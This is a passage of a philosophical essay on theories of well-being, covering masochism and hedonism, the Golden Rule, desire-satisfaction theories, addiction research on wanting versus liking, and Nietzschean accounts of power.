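Masochism is more awkward for people who define unpleasantness in terms of desire. In *Liking That It Hurts*, Mitchell (2022) attacks the view that a pain is unpleasant because the person having it wants the experience to stop, and wants this for its own sake. Mitchell argues that at least some masochists want the experience to continue, also for its own sake. The desire view then implies that their pain isn't unpleasant, but they say they like it *because* it hurts, and a pain that didn't hurt wouldn't interest them.

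A defender of the desire view could say that masochists do want the pain to stop, but accept it for the sake of something else. Mitchell replies that this makes masochists too much like dental patients. If a drill hits a nerve during a root canal, the patient may accept the agony for the sake of a healthy tooth, but no patient would say "I like that it hurts".

Heathwood, one of Mitchell's targets, argues in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2006) that a sensation is pleasant if the person feeling it wants to feel it for its own sake, and he would explain pain by the opposite desire. He excludes cases where someone wants a sensation only because it is useful. Someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but that doesn't make the sting a pleasure. The masochist wants the sensation for how it feels, so he is harder to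 exclude than this person or Crisp's stressed artist.

Heathwood could borrow from Klein and say that the masochist has two desires about the same experience. He wants the stinging to stop, which makes it unpleasant, and he wants the feeling of being near his limit to go on, which makes it pleasant. This would distinguish him from the dental patient, who doesn't want any part of the drilling for its own sake.

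Mitchell rejects this reply. He doubts that one pain can be both pleasant and unpleasant, and he thinks the reply reduces masochism to an everyday conflict of desires, when it should be more perverse or irrational than that. The second complaint is weak. A child with a loose tooth isn't perverse, and a theory of pain has no obvious need to make sexual masochists irrational. His doubt about mixed experiences is more serious, but the masochists Defrin studied seem to have reported something like them. Mitchell doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and on balance the desire account seems able to survive his argument.

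Even if Mitchell is right, he has refuted only an account of unpleasantness, not hedonism. Bramble, who thinks pleasures and pains differ in how they feel, could accept the whole argument. He would then have to explain how an experience can feel good and bad at once, but that might be no stranger than a sauce tasting both sweet and sour.

### What follows for the two kinds of hedonism

On this evidence, masochism doesn't refute psychological hedonism. People who seek pain for enjoyment, relief or an endorphin rush are acting as a psychological hedonist would expect. A counterexample would be someone who wants an unpleasant experience for its own sake and expects no pleasure or relief from it. None of these researchers looked for such a person, and "I like that it hurts" doesn't describe one, because the speaker is saying they like the pain.

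The studies don't support psychological hedonism either. If we count any sensation that people want for its own sake as a pleasure, as Heathwood does, then masochists fit the theory by definition, and we learn nothing about human motivation from them.

Prudential hedonism can also account for masochism, and more easily. Suppose a masochist finds an hour of being whipped unpleasant at −4 and pleasant at +6. A hedonist can say that the unpleasantness is bad for the masochist, the pleasure is good for him, and the hour adds 2 to his well-being. If the masochist says that the hurt isn't bad for him at all, the hedonist can count the −4 as zero, so the hour adds 6.

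A hedonist can accept that pain is good for a masochist as a means to pleasure, or as a necessary part of something enjoyable. So it is no objection to hedonism that he would have had no pleasure without the pain. But masochism does show that we can't infer someone's well-being from what is happening to their body. A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant isn't enough either, because +2 could describe a mild pleasure or a large one mixed with a lot of pain.

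### The masochist and the Golden Rule

Masochism causes a different problem for people who want to turn their own idea of the good into a rule for everyone. Under the Golden Rule, we should treat others as we would want them to treat us, so a masochist who wants to be whipped would have to whip other people. George Bernard Shaw made the general point in 1903, when he advised against doing to others what you would like them to do to you, because their tastes may be different.

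The literal rule fails in ordinary cases as well. Harry Gensler, a philosopher who spent much of his career defending a version of the rule, gives the example of a patient who wants a doctor to take out her appendix. If she followed the rule literally, she would have to take out the doctor's. She would be making the same mistake as the masochist, copying an action into a situation where it no longer makes sense. Whipping is good for the masochist because he enjoys it, and that reason doesn't apply to someone who hates it.

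Hare dealt with this in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He imagines a man who wants to practise the trumpet next door to someone who likes listening to classical records. The trumpeter wouldn't mind hearing a trumpet through the wall, so he has to imagine being in his neighbour's place with his neighbour's tastes, and then ask whether he can accept a rule that allows the playing. In the same way, the masochist has to imagine being whipped and hating it, and he presumably can't accept a rule that allows whipping people who hate it.

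It would go too far to let the other person's wishes decide everything. Kant complained in a footnote to the *Groundwork* that a criminal could use the Golden Rule against the judge, who would not want to go to prison if she were in his place. Gensler avoids this problem by asking what the judge is willing *now* to have done to her in a case where she is the criminal. His rule is to treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation, where the situation includes the other person's desires. The judge can consent now to being punished if she ever commits the same crime. Likewise, a parent can stop a toddler putting his fingers in an electric socket, however much he wants to, because she is glad that someone would have done the same for her.

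Neither version of the rule stops someone who believes that suffering is good for the soul and sincerely consents to being whipped even in a case where he would hate it. Hare called such people fanatics, and accepted that asking them to be consistent may not change their minds. The reformulated rule stops people from imposing their tastes on others, but not from imposing an ideal they would also impose on themselves.

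A hedonist can use the reformulated rule by asking what the other person would enjoy, but Hare asks what the other person wants. The trumpeter's neighbour might want a silent evening to finish his tax return, even though he wouldn't enjoy doing it.

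## Getting what one wants as the good

Desire theorists hold that getting what we want is what makes our lives go well. If the trumpeter keeps quiet and his neighbour finishes the tax return, the neighbour has got what he wanted. A desire is satisfied when the thing we want happens, even if we feel nothing. So a woman who wants to write a great novel doesn't get her wish from Nozick's machine, which gives her only the experience of writing one.

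Economists did much to make this theory popular. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), the early welfare economist A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of mind and used people's desires only to measure it. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated getting what one prefers as welfare itself. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* attributes part of the theory's appeal to the fact that anyone can observe what people choose, while happiness is known only through introspection. Many philosophers are drawn to the theory for a different reason, Railton's principle that what is good for us must be able to attract us.

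### The simple sum

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a very simple version of the theory. Each fulfilled desire adds its strength to a person's well-being, and each frustrated desire subtracts its strength:

W = (total strength of fulfilled desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires)

Suppose Carla has three desires: to finish her novel (strength 8), to make up with her sister (strength 5) and to own a boat (strength 3). She finishes the novel and makes up with her sister but never gets the boat, so her well-being is 8 + 5 − 3 = 10.

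The sum includes only what people want for its own sake. A skier who wants snow only so that she can ski gains nothing from it if she has to cancel her trip. Finishing his tax return probably doesn't count for the neighbour either, since he presumably wants to do it only to avoid a fine.

### Wanting things that are bad for us

A man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so eating it adds to his sum of satisfied desires. Many desire theorists avoid this result by counting only informed desires, which are the desires a person would have if they knew and fully appreciated the relevant facts. Harsanyi's example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for the wrong medicine, is a weaker test than the pie. Ron wants the medicine only as a means to getting well, so the simple sum already excludes that desire.

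Heathwood thinks the simple sum can pass it. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate many of his later desires. If he wants the pie with a strength of 4 and the illness frustrates desires with a total strength of 30, eating it leaves him at −26 and refusing it leaves him at −4. We can see that eating it is good in itself by comparing the two lives only up to the moment before he falls ill, because up to then the life with the pie looks better. The same reply covers people who avoid the dentist even though they know they will get toothache. Appealing to informed desires doesn't help much with these cases, because the people already have the information.

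Appealing to informed desires creates a new problem. James Griffin imagined someone who dislikes caviar but would love it if he fully appreciated its taste. If informed desires determine what is good for him, giving him caviar now does him a favour, even though he dislikes it. Railton's solution is to ask what a fully informed version of the man would want for his actual, uninformed self. However, Heathwood points out that the informed version might despise the actual one and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the informed version wants what is good for the actual man, but that would make the definition of his good circular.

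Harsanyi answers more simply that an informed person would want to eat caviar with a trained palate but not with an untrained one. This gives the right result for caviar, but only by making that result depend on the man's actual tastes, so it removes much of the difference between informed and actual desires.

### Desires that change

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, describes a man who has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but comes to prefer easy listening a week before. If his old desires count, we should apparently make him listen to rock and roll. Richard Brandt gave up the desire theory because of cases like this. Heathwood's solution is to count a desire only if the person still has it when it is satisfied, so the man should have easy listening. The rule also explains why a gadget ordered from a late-night advert does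 people no good if they no longer want it when it arrives.

The timing rule has trouble with regret. Suppose a woman has wanted for years to go skydiving on her fortieth birthday, but dreads it when the day comes, stays at home, and spends the rest of her life regretting that she didn't jump. Heathwood suggests that it may have been in her interest to make herself jump. If so, her later wishes about the past count but her earlier wishes about the future don't. This is odd, though he explains it by saying that we can know that a wish about the past has come true, but can't yet experience the fulfilment of a wish about the future.

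Another difficulty is that we can raise the sum by changing what people want. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests and become one, or take a pill that makes her want, just as strongly, to remain a pilot. The sum seems to be the same either way, but most people would think she should take the tests. Yu replies that a realistic Faith has other desires that the story leaves out, such as a desire not to have her mind altered artificially. This is probably true of most pilots, but if Faith had no such desires, the two options would again be equally good for her.

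### Desires that adapt to deprivation

Changing a desire can be sensible. Yu's example is a man who badly wants to be taller and would be better off if he were content with his height. It is much more disturbing when people stop wanting an education because they can't have one. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum are among the best-known critics of desire theories on these grounds. A girl whose family won't send her to school might grow up wanting only enough food and a kind husband. If she gets both, adding up her satisfied and unsatisfied desires won't show that she missed anything.

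A desire theorist can compare the girl's life with the one she would have had if she had gone to school. She might have come to want books, friends and a job of her own choosing, and might have got many of them. Heathwood argues that a man who likes Mozart may be better off than his twin who likes Muzak, because his desires are stronger and he is less likely to get bored. The girl may likewise have lost a great deal by wanting fewer things. But if her few desires are strong enough, her total desire satisfaction could be as high as an educated woman's.

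Appealing to informed desires helps if the girl would want an education once she understood what it was like. Harsanyi thinks we can usually assume that people, if better informed, would want what most knowledgeable people value. But she might know exactly what she is missing and have stopped wanting it because wanting it was painful. Desire theorists can't simply ignore her adapted desires either, because they would then have to say that food and a kind husband do her no good. So they can explain why adaptation is often bad for people, but not why it would be bad in every case that worries their critics.

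### Single desires or whole lives

The simple sum is a "summative" theory because it adds up individual desires. Parfit objected that it implies we should addict people to a drug and give them a lifetime's supply of it. He preferred a "global" theory, which counts only people's desires about their whole lives or large parts of them. Carla's best life would then be the one she most wants to lead, even if it fulfilled fewer of her desires.

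Babies and dogs have no desires about their whole lives. Plant points out in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that if only such desires count, a dog has no well-being, so setting it on fire would not make it worse off. We could use a different theory for animals, but then at some point in our evolutionary history a child would have fallen under one theory and its almost identical parents under the other.

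Plant also argues that the global theory is the same as the view that well-being is satisfaction with one's life. If so, people could make their lives perfect by judging them to be perfect. That implication is a good objection to the life satisfaction theory but a weaker one to the global theory. A man who wants above all for his marriage to last can't save it by deciding that his life is going well, and he usually can't stop wanting it to last just by choosing to.

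### Base and pointless desires

John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who wants only to count blades of grass on well-trimmed lawns. Fred Feldman imagined a terrorist who wants above all to see children suffer, and succeeds. If wellbeing is simply the sum of satisfied desires, both men could be doing very well. More information wouldn't necessarily change what they want, since the terrorist may know exactly what he is doing.

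Heathwood accepts that the terrorist and the grass counter are both doing well. He says we also judge lives by their virtue, dignity and achievements, and that we confuse these judgements with judgements about well-being. He adds that the terrorist's success is maddening partly because such a horrible person is doing so well. This explanation is convincing for the terrorist but less so for the grass counter. His parents might wish he had wanted something else, and they would probably say they wished it for his sake. Heathwood replies that we would harm the man by stopping him. That is probably true, but it shows only that counting grass is good for him given his desires.

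Harsanyi avoids the problem by attributing the counting to a psychological disturbance rather than a genuine preference. He finds this explanation more plausible the more pointless the behaviour seems. But this treats pointlessness as evidence that a desire isn't genuine, which is awkward for someone who thinks that people's own preferences should decide what is good for them.

### Wanting to be badly off

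A man who feels guilty about his past crimes wants to be badly off, so he takes a boring and exhausting job. Suppose the job frustrates two desires, each with a strength of 3, and his desire to be badly off has a strength of 4. His well-being is −3 − 3 + 4 = −2. There is no contradiction, because he is still badly off after the satisfaction of that desire is counted.

The trouble starts if he wants to be badly off with a strength of 10.

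1. Leaving that desire aside, his well-being is −6.
2. If he is badly off, he gets his wish. This adds 10 and brings him to +4, so he isn't badly off.
3. If he isn't badly off, he doesn't get his wish. This subtracts 10 and brings him to −16, so he is badly off.
4. So he is badly off if and only if he isn't.

With these numbers, the contradiction appears whenever the wish has a strength of 6 or more.

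Heathwood replies that the paradox is about desire, not well-being. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires be fulfilled, then it is fulfilled if and only if it isn't, whatever we think about well-being. Perhaps nobody can have such a desire, in which case the guilty man's paradox may disappear too. This reply is reasonable, but hedonists are still in a better position because they can work out how badly off the man is from how he feels. A desire theorist can't assign him any level of well-being until someone solves the paradox.

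### One formula with different contents

The desire theory applies the same formula to everyone, whether they want opera or an allotment. The summative version also covers babies and animals, if they have desires. Everyone seeks what they want, though few people seek "fulfilled desires" as such.

People's desires conflict. If two sisters each want to live alone in their late mother's house, at least one of them will be disappointed. They could both aim to fulfil as many of everyone's desires as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones, but they would need a moral reason to adopt that aim. They would also have to decide how to treat desires about other people's lives.

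Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never finds out. It seems implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, and Heathwood thinks that cases like this probably refute the simple sum. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, but on that view football fans might gain nothing when their team wins.

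Heathwood instead proposes that people benefit only if they are aware of getting what they want. In the version he prefers, they only need to believe that they are getting it. But this brings back the problem of the experience machine, because a woman in the tank believes that she has written a great novel. Yu adds a problem for any version that requires awareness. Two businessmen want to be loved and respected, and neither has any belief about whether he is. Only one of them is, and he seems better off, even though they are aware of the same things.

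### Malicious desires

Some people want others to do badly. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes "money burning" and other laboratory games designed to study people's willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

A rule to fulfil as many desires as possible would have to count malicious ones too. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority who find even the presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, the rule might favour removing the minority. Hare replied that no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires needn't be intense if enough people have them. If ten people would each lose 1,000 units of well-being by being expelled, a majority of 10,001 could outweigh that loss by gaining one unit each.

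Ronald Dworkin proposed ignoring "external" preferences, which are about what other people do or get, and counting only "personal" ones, about what we do or get ourselves. BLTC Research's *Preference* says he wanted to avoid double counting. Suppose a town can build either a theatre for Ann or a pool for Ben. Carl won't use either but wants Ben to have his pool, so the pool wins by two to one. Dworkin would say that Ben's interest has counted twice. A desire theorist could reply that each person's desire has counted once, and that Carl will be disappointed if the theatre wins. Dworkin's answer relies on people's right to equal consideration and respect, a moral standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

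Dworkin's proposal would also exclude kind desires, such as a mother's wish for her children to be happy after her death. If we exclude only malicious desires, someone has to judge which ones are malicious. Prejudice can also look like a personal preference. A man who wants to live on a street without black neighbours has a preference about where he lives, but it comes from his attitude to other people.

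Harsanyi also wants to leave out external preferences, but only when we decide what society should promote. He can therefore say that bigots are worse off when the minority stays, but that society should give this no weight. This fits his view that only a person's own informed preferences can define what is good for that person. But it means that society can't aim only to give people what they want. Chang openly accepts this, and argues that social welfare should depend on fairness as well as on how far people get what they want.

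## Addiction: wanting something without enjoying it

A heroin user may want the next dose more than anything else, plan the whole day around getting it, and barely enjoy it when it comes. Addictive desires are a problem for desire theorists because satisfying them seems to do so little for the person who has them, whereas the problem with malicious desires is that satisfying them hurts other people.

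Critics also cite addiction as evidence against hedonism. If people pursue drugs they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy, and aren't trying to escape pain, then psychological hedonism is false, though prudential hedonism could still be true. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone does pursue drugs in this way.

### How craving can outgrow pleasure

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed the incentive-sensitization theory instead. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they point out that people get addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. People also relapse months or years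 after withdrawal has ended.

1. Someone takes a drug repeatedly, with gaps between the bouts.
2. In vulnerable people, this sensitises the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of brain pathways involved in reward, so that the drug releases more dopamine than it did at first.
3. The change lasts for months or years after the person stops taking the drug.
4. Dopamine makes rewards, and the cues that people associate with them, attractive and hard to ignore. Robinson and Berridge call this "wanting". Dopamine doesn't produce the pleasure of getting the reward, which they call "liking".
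5. So the sight of a syringe, or a vivid thought of one, triggers more and more wanting, while liking stays the same or falls.

Wanting in this sense is a pull towards something. People may be unaware of it, or feel it while sincerely hoping to give up a drug. It also comes in bursts that depend on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, but start to near the end, when they will soon be able to have one.

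Robinson and Berridge don't claim that this happens to everyone who takes drugs. Only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4 per cent of patients who take prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem with them.

### Liking without wanting, and the reverse, in rats

Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used these reactions to test whether dopamine produces pleasure. They destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two of the rats' reward areas. Rats with this much damage don't eat, even when food is in front of them, and starve unless someone feeds them. But they still reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine, and could still learn to dislike a taste they had liked. Facial reactions are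 only indirect evidence of pleasure, but the result is hard to explain if dopamine is what makes food enjoyable.

Addiction would involve the opposite, wanting without liking. A later experiment by Berridge and a different Robinson, Mike Robinson, comes close to showing this. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013) describes how they taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was followed by sugar and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

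The researchers then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers showed them the levers again, without any salt. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase. The rats had always found such salty water disgusting, so a memory of enjoying it can't explain why they wanted the lever.

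However, over 80 per cent of the rats also licked their lips or paws at the lever, as if they liked it. So the experiment shows that wanting doesn't need a history of pleasure, but not whether it can occur without any liking. Dopamine's role in the result is also uncertain. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons in salt-deprived rats responded strongly to the taste of salt, but blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a central reward area, didn't change the rats' appetite for salt.

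Better evidence of wanting without liking comes from rats that sought out electric shocks. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever the rats came across an electrified rod. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the stimulation doesn't seem to have made the shocks any less unpleasant. This shows that a brain can generate a strong attraction to something purely painful, but not that drugs do this to people, since the researchers stimulated the brain directly.

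### Wanting and liking in people

Robinson and Berridge cite several experiments in which suppressing people's dopamine reduced how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, also give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are too apathetic to seek such things out.

Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45 per cent of patients who take them develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sex. Other patients take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and some visit several neurologists to get it. These patients don't like the medicine any more than others do. In one study of such patients, those whose brains released more dopamine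 after a dose reported wanting the drug more compulsively, but not liking it more. Untreated Parkinson's patients are less likely than other people to have addictions, so it is hard to blame the disease or the patients' characters for these compulsions.

In an experiment by Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They said that both buttons were giving them a placebo, and often insisted that they were trying each equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. It seems unlikely that they were choosing it for a pleasure they didn't notice.

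Wanting can also grow without any loss of pleasure. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high. This fits the theory, which requires only that wanting grow more than liking. But addicts who get no pleasure from their drug are probably extreme cases, and Robinson and Berridge say that wanting a drug without liking it may happen only in a few people. They are also summarising other people's experiments in support of their own theory, so a less committed reviewer might have found that the evidence fits it less neatly.

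### Rival explanations

The older explanation survives in the opponent-process theory. According to this theory, the pleasure of a drug sets off an unpleasant counter-reaction, which grows with repeated use until avoiding it becomes the main reason for taking the drug. George Koob and his colleagues attribute the counter-reaction partly to the brain's stress systems. The theory explains why the first days without a drug are so hard, but it explains relapse less well, because withdrawal usually fades within days or weeks. Other kinds of distress might bring people back to the drug later, but some people reportedly relapse after a promotion or a lottery win, when they presumably have less distress to escape.

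Another theory is that addiction is a habit. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) describes a habit as a response that a stimulus still triggers after the reward has lost its value, as when an animal keeps working for food even though it is too full to want it. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie was once telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Habit explains lapses like this well, but someone who has to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a price can't do all of that automatically.

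Some researchers argue that taking drugs is a choice like any other. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, and even severely addicted people will abstain for a while if the incentives are good enough. Robinson and Berridge accept that addicts make choices, but think that craving distorts them. They compare an addict to a starving person, who might turn down food once or twice but would find it almost impossible to do so every time. This seems a fair answer to the view that responding to incentives rules out compulsion. It also suggests that the two sides disagree partly about what "compulsive" means.

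The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the boldest version of the choice view in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, people know that using a drug now will increase their appetite for it later and may damage their health, and they plan their lives with this in mind. They start only if the drug seems worth it overall. The model implies that smokers will cut down as soon as they learn that cigarettes will be more expensive next year. It also implies that addicts, however unhappy, would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them. This is hard to believe of people who sincerely try to quit and keep failing, and even harder to believe of the cocaine users who didn't know which button they preferred.

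### Does the theory fit opioids?

Most of the original evidence for incentive sensitization came from stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine. If the theory doesn't apply to heroin, it leaves out one of the best-known addictions. Robinson and Berridge (2026) conclude in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that the theory does apply.

The main objection comes from brain scans. When researchers gave heroin to people who had been addicted for years, the participants got high but the scans showed no rise in dopamine. A second study by the same group found that expecting heroin didn't raise it either. These results fit the claim that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure, but they count against the claim that it drives opioid addiction.

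Robinson and Berridge reply that the participants were on methadone and had taken their last dose only 24 hours before the scans, when tolerance could have hidden any sensitisation. In other scans, opioids did raise dopamine in people who weren't dependent on them. Morphine changed the signal by only 8 or 9 per cent, but the scans are so insensitive that this could mean about a fivefold rise in dopamine. Studies using more sensitive methods in animals also show that opioids increase dopamine, although results are mixed when animals give themselves heroin.

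The human evidence about cues is better. In one study, reminders of drugs activated heroin users' reward areas more than appetising food did, while the reverse was true of people who didn't use heroin. Cue-triggered craving and brain activity also predict relapse in some studies. The theory predicts these results, but the scans measure general brain activity, not dopamine. Robinson and Berridge call the human evidence on dopamine release scant and somewhat contradictory. They suggest checking whether opioid cues release more dopamine in persistently addicted people than in casual users, which would be a much more direct test.

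### What addiction means for hedonists

A psychological hedonist could say that addicts take drugs to get rid of the craving itself, which may be unpleasant even when withdrawal is over. This is probably true of many addicts. The hedonist could add that others wrongly expect to enjoy the drug, since people can aim at a pleasure they won't get. But neither explanation fits Fischman's cocaine users, who thought both buttons were useless. The hedonist would have to say that they weren't aiming at anything when they favoured the cocaine, because they didn't know they were doing it.

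That reply may work for pressing a button, but not for someone who spends all day looking for a dealer. If such a person expects neither pleasure nor relief, psychological hedonism is false. No single study has established all of this about one person, but the evidence as a whole makes it likely that such people exist. It is even stronger evidence against the idea that people want things in proportion to the pleasure they expect. As *Does Addiction Have A Subject?* puts it, desire on Robinson and Berridge's theory isn't "a persistent striving for a maximum of pleasure".

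Prudential hedonists can more easily explain why addiction is bad for people. They can say that it brings misery and makes people give up enjoyable things for a drug that they may not enjoy much. On their view, the strength of the craving doesn't make the drug any better for the person. Berridge and Aldridge use economic terms to draw a related distinction between "decision utility", which is how much weight something has in a person's choices, and "experienced utility", which is how good it feels. Craving can raise decision utility without raising experienced utility, so a hedonist has good reason not to measure well-being by what people choose.

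Hedonists have to accept that a drinker who still loves whisky gets something good from each glass. This is a small concession, because they can add that the whisky is ruining the rest of his life.

### Parfit's harmless drug

A summative desire theory, which adds up a person's fulfilled and frustrated desires, can also explain why most addicts are badly off. Typical addicts want to keep a job, see their children and stop taking the drug, and are failing at all three. But the theory also implies that a stronger craving makes a life better, as long as the person can always satisfy it. Parfit designed his best-known objection to isolate this implication.

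Suppose Parfit injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. He gives you a lifetime's supply, so you never have to wait that long. The injections don't feel good or bad either, and the rest of each day goes on as before. You would slightly prefer not to be addicted, mainly because you have to remember to carry the drug with you.

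Say the morning desire has a strength of 9 and your wish not to be addicted has a strength of 4, and count each of them once a day. Over a week, the drug changes your well-being as follows:

Summative theory: (7 × 9) − (7 × 4) = +35

Global theory: −(7 × 4) = −28

On the global theory, only your wish not to be addicted counts, because that wish is about a large part of your life and the morning desires are not. According to the summative theory, Parfit has made you better off by addicting you, and doubling the strength of the craving would greatly increase the benefit. A hedonist would say the drug has made no difference to your well-being, apart from any annoyance it causes.

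Parfit rejects the obvious repair, which is to ignore desires that people would prefer not to have. Someone in agony has an intense desire for it to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire, because without it the experience wouldn't be agony. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that the pain isn't bad for them.

### How a desire theorist can reply

Heathwood doubts that Parfit's case is possible, because it requires you to strongly want the injection, know that you are getting it, and go on wanting it while it happens, yet feel no pleasure at all. Parfit himself thinks that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it, so on his view the injections should be pleasant. If they are, the drug is no worse than a cup of coffee that you look forward to every morning.

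Heathwood also thinks that the word "addiction" biases us. A standard psychology textbook defines addiction partly by the distress or harm it causes, and Parfit's drug causes almost none. Your wish to be free of it may then be like the guilt someone feels about innocent pleasures because of her strict religious upbringing. She would be best off losing the guilt, but if she can't, she may as well enjoy herself. The comparison is good if the injections are enjoyable, but if they aren't, she gets enjoyment from her pleasures that you don't get from the drug.

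Heathwood points out that Parfit's account of the global theory never makes clear which desires count as global. A young man's hope of becoming a philosopher isn't about his whole life, yet it surely ought to count. If it counts because it concerns a part of his life that he can consider as a whole, then the desire for each morning's injection might count too, since he can also consider that part of his life as a whole.

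Heathwood accepts that people can benefit from desires that someone else gave them. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you if it fulfilled far more of your desires than the old one, although he would refuse the offer himself and doesn't think refusing would be irrational. By the same reasoning, a company or an AI system that gave people a harmless craving and then satisfied it would benefit them.

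Research on addiction seems to weaken Heathwood's doubt about whether the drug case is possible. If wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, a person could presumably have a lot of one and none of the other. Heathwood can answer this, because he thinks that getting what we want guarantees pleasure only in one sense of "desire". A desire theorist could count only desires in that sense and exclude mere cravings. The drug would then do you no good, which is what most people think. But the theorist would have to explain why a craving doesn't count when satisfying it brings no pleasure, while a man's wish not to be deceived by his friends counts even if he never finds out whether it has come true.

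## Power as the good, and whether everyone can have it

Power helps people get what they want, whatever that is, so a desire theorist has good reason to value it as a means. Those who think power is the good have to show that it is also valuable in itself.

"Power" can mean power over others or power to act, and the two are easy to confuse. Power over others is control of what they do, such as a prison governor's control of when inmates eat and sleep. Power to act is the ability to do or be what one chooses. Learning to drive, for example, gives a person more of it. People often get both kinds together, since someone with enough money can buy a yacht and hire a crew. But a person can have much more of one than the other. A hermit who grows his own food has a good deal of power to act and none over anybody else. A government minister may command thousands of officials and have little say in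 how she spends her day.

### Hobbes, Adler and Nietzsche

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He argued that even someone content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping it without getting more, because other people are getting more too. Hobbes also defined a person's power as his present means of getting some future good. On this definition, everyone has a reason to seek power, but only for the sake of something else, so power can't be what ultimately makes a life go well.

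Alfred Adler thought that everyone feels inferior because every child is small and weak beside adults, and that everyone strives to overcome this feeling. In his later work he treated the wish to dominate others as an unhealthy form of this striving. Healthy people, in his view, combine the striving with "social interest", a sense of belonging with others and caring how they fare. For example, a boy with a stammer who becomes a fine public speaker overcomes a weakness without making anyone else worse off. The theory's weakness is that it fits almost anything people do. Karl Popper, who had worked with Adler, complained that it could explain equally well why one man drowns a child and another dies trying to save one, since each may be proving to himself that he dares to do it.

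Hobbes and Adler were mainly describing what drives people, whereas Nietzsche, in *The Antichrist*, makes power the standard of value. He calls good "whatever augments the feeling of power, the will to power, power itself", and says that happiness is the feeling that power is growing and resistance is overcome. A hedonist could agree that the feeling is good, because it is pleasant. Nozick's experience machine could supply it to someone floating helplessly in a tank. So Nietzsche disagrees with hedonists only if he means that power itself is good, whether or not anyone enjoys it. He also wasn't recommending power for everybody, since a few lines later he says that the weak should perish and that others should help them do so.

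### Power as overcoming resistance

Several scholars reject the obvious reading of Nietzsche's will to power as praise of tyrants. Katsafanas, in *The Problem of Normative Authority in Kant, Hegel, and Nietzsche*, points out that Nietzsche finds it in people who pursue knowledge, compete in sport or write novels. People choose these activities partly because they are difficult. Marathon runners want a long race, and chess players usually look for an opponent who is about as good as they are, or slightly better. But they also want to overcome the difficulty, and a runner who collapses after five miles hasn't done that. Katsafanas therefore adopts the definition in Bernard Reginster's *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), which describes the will to power as "a will to the very activity of overcoming resistance".

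Nobody can pursue power in this sense without also pursuing something else. The runner has to want to finish the race before its length can be an obstacle to her. John Richardson, another Nietzsche scholar, says that the will to power is about how we will things, not what we will. It also can't be finally satisfied, since a runner who has finished one race needs another.

Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, doubts Reginster's definition of power. An omnipotent being would get every wish at once and never meet resistance, so by that definition it would be powerless. Huddleston thinks that power can also be the capacity to achieve one's goals, or the state of having achieved them and rightly feeling successful. People can want either of these without wanting obstacles, just as a pilot can want to reach the airport without wanting to fly through the clouds on the way.

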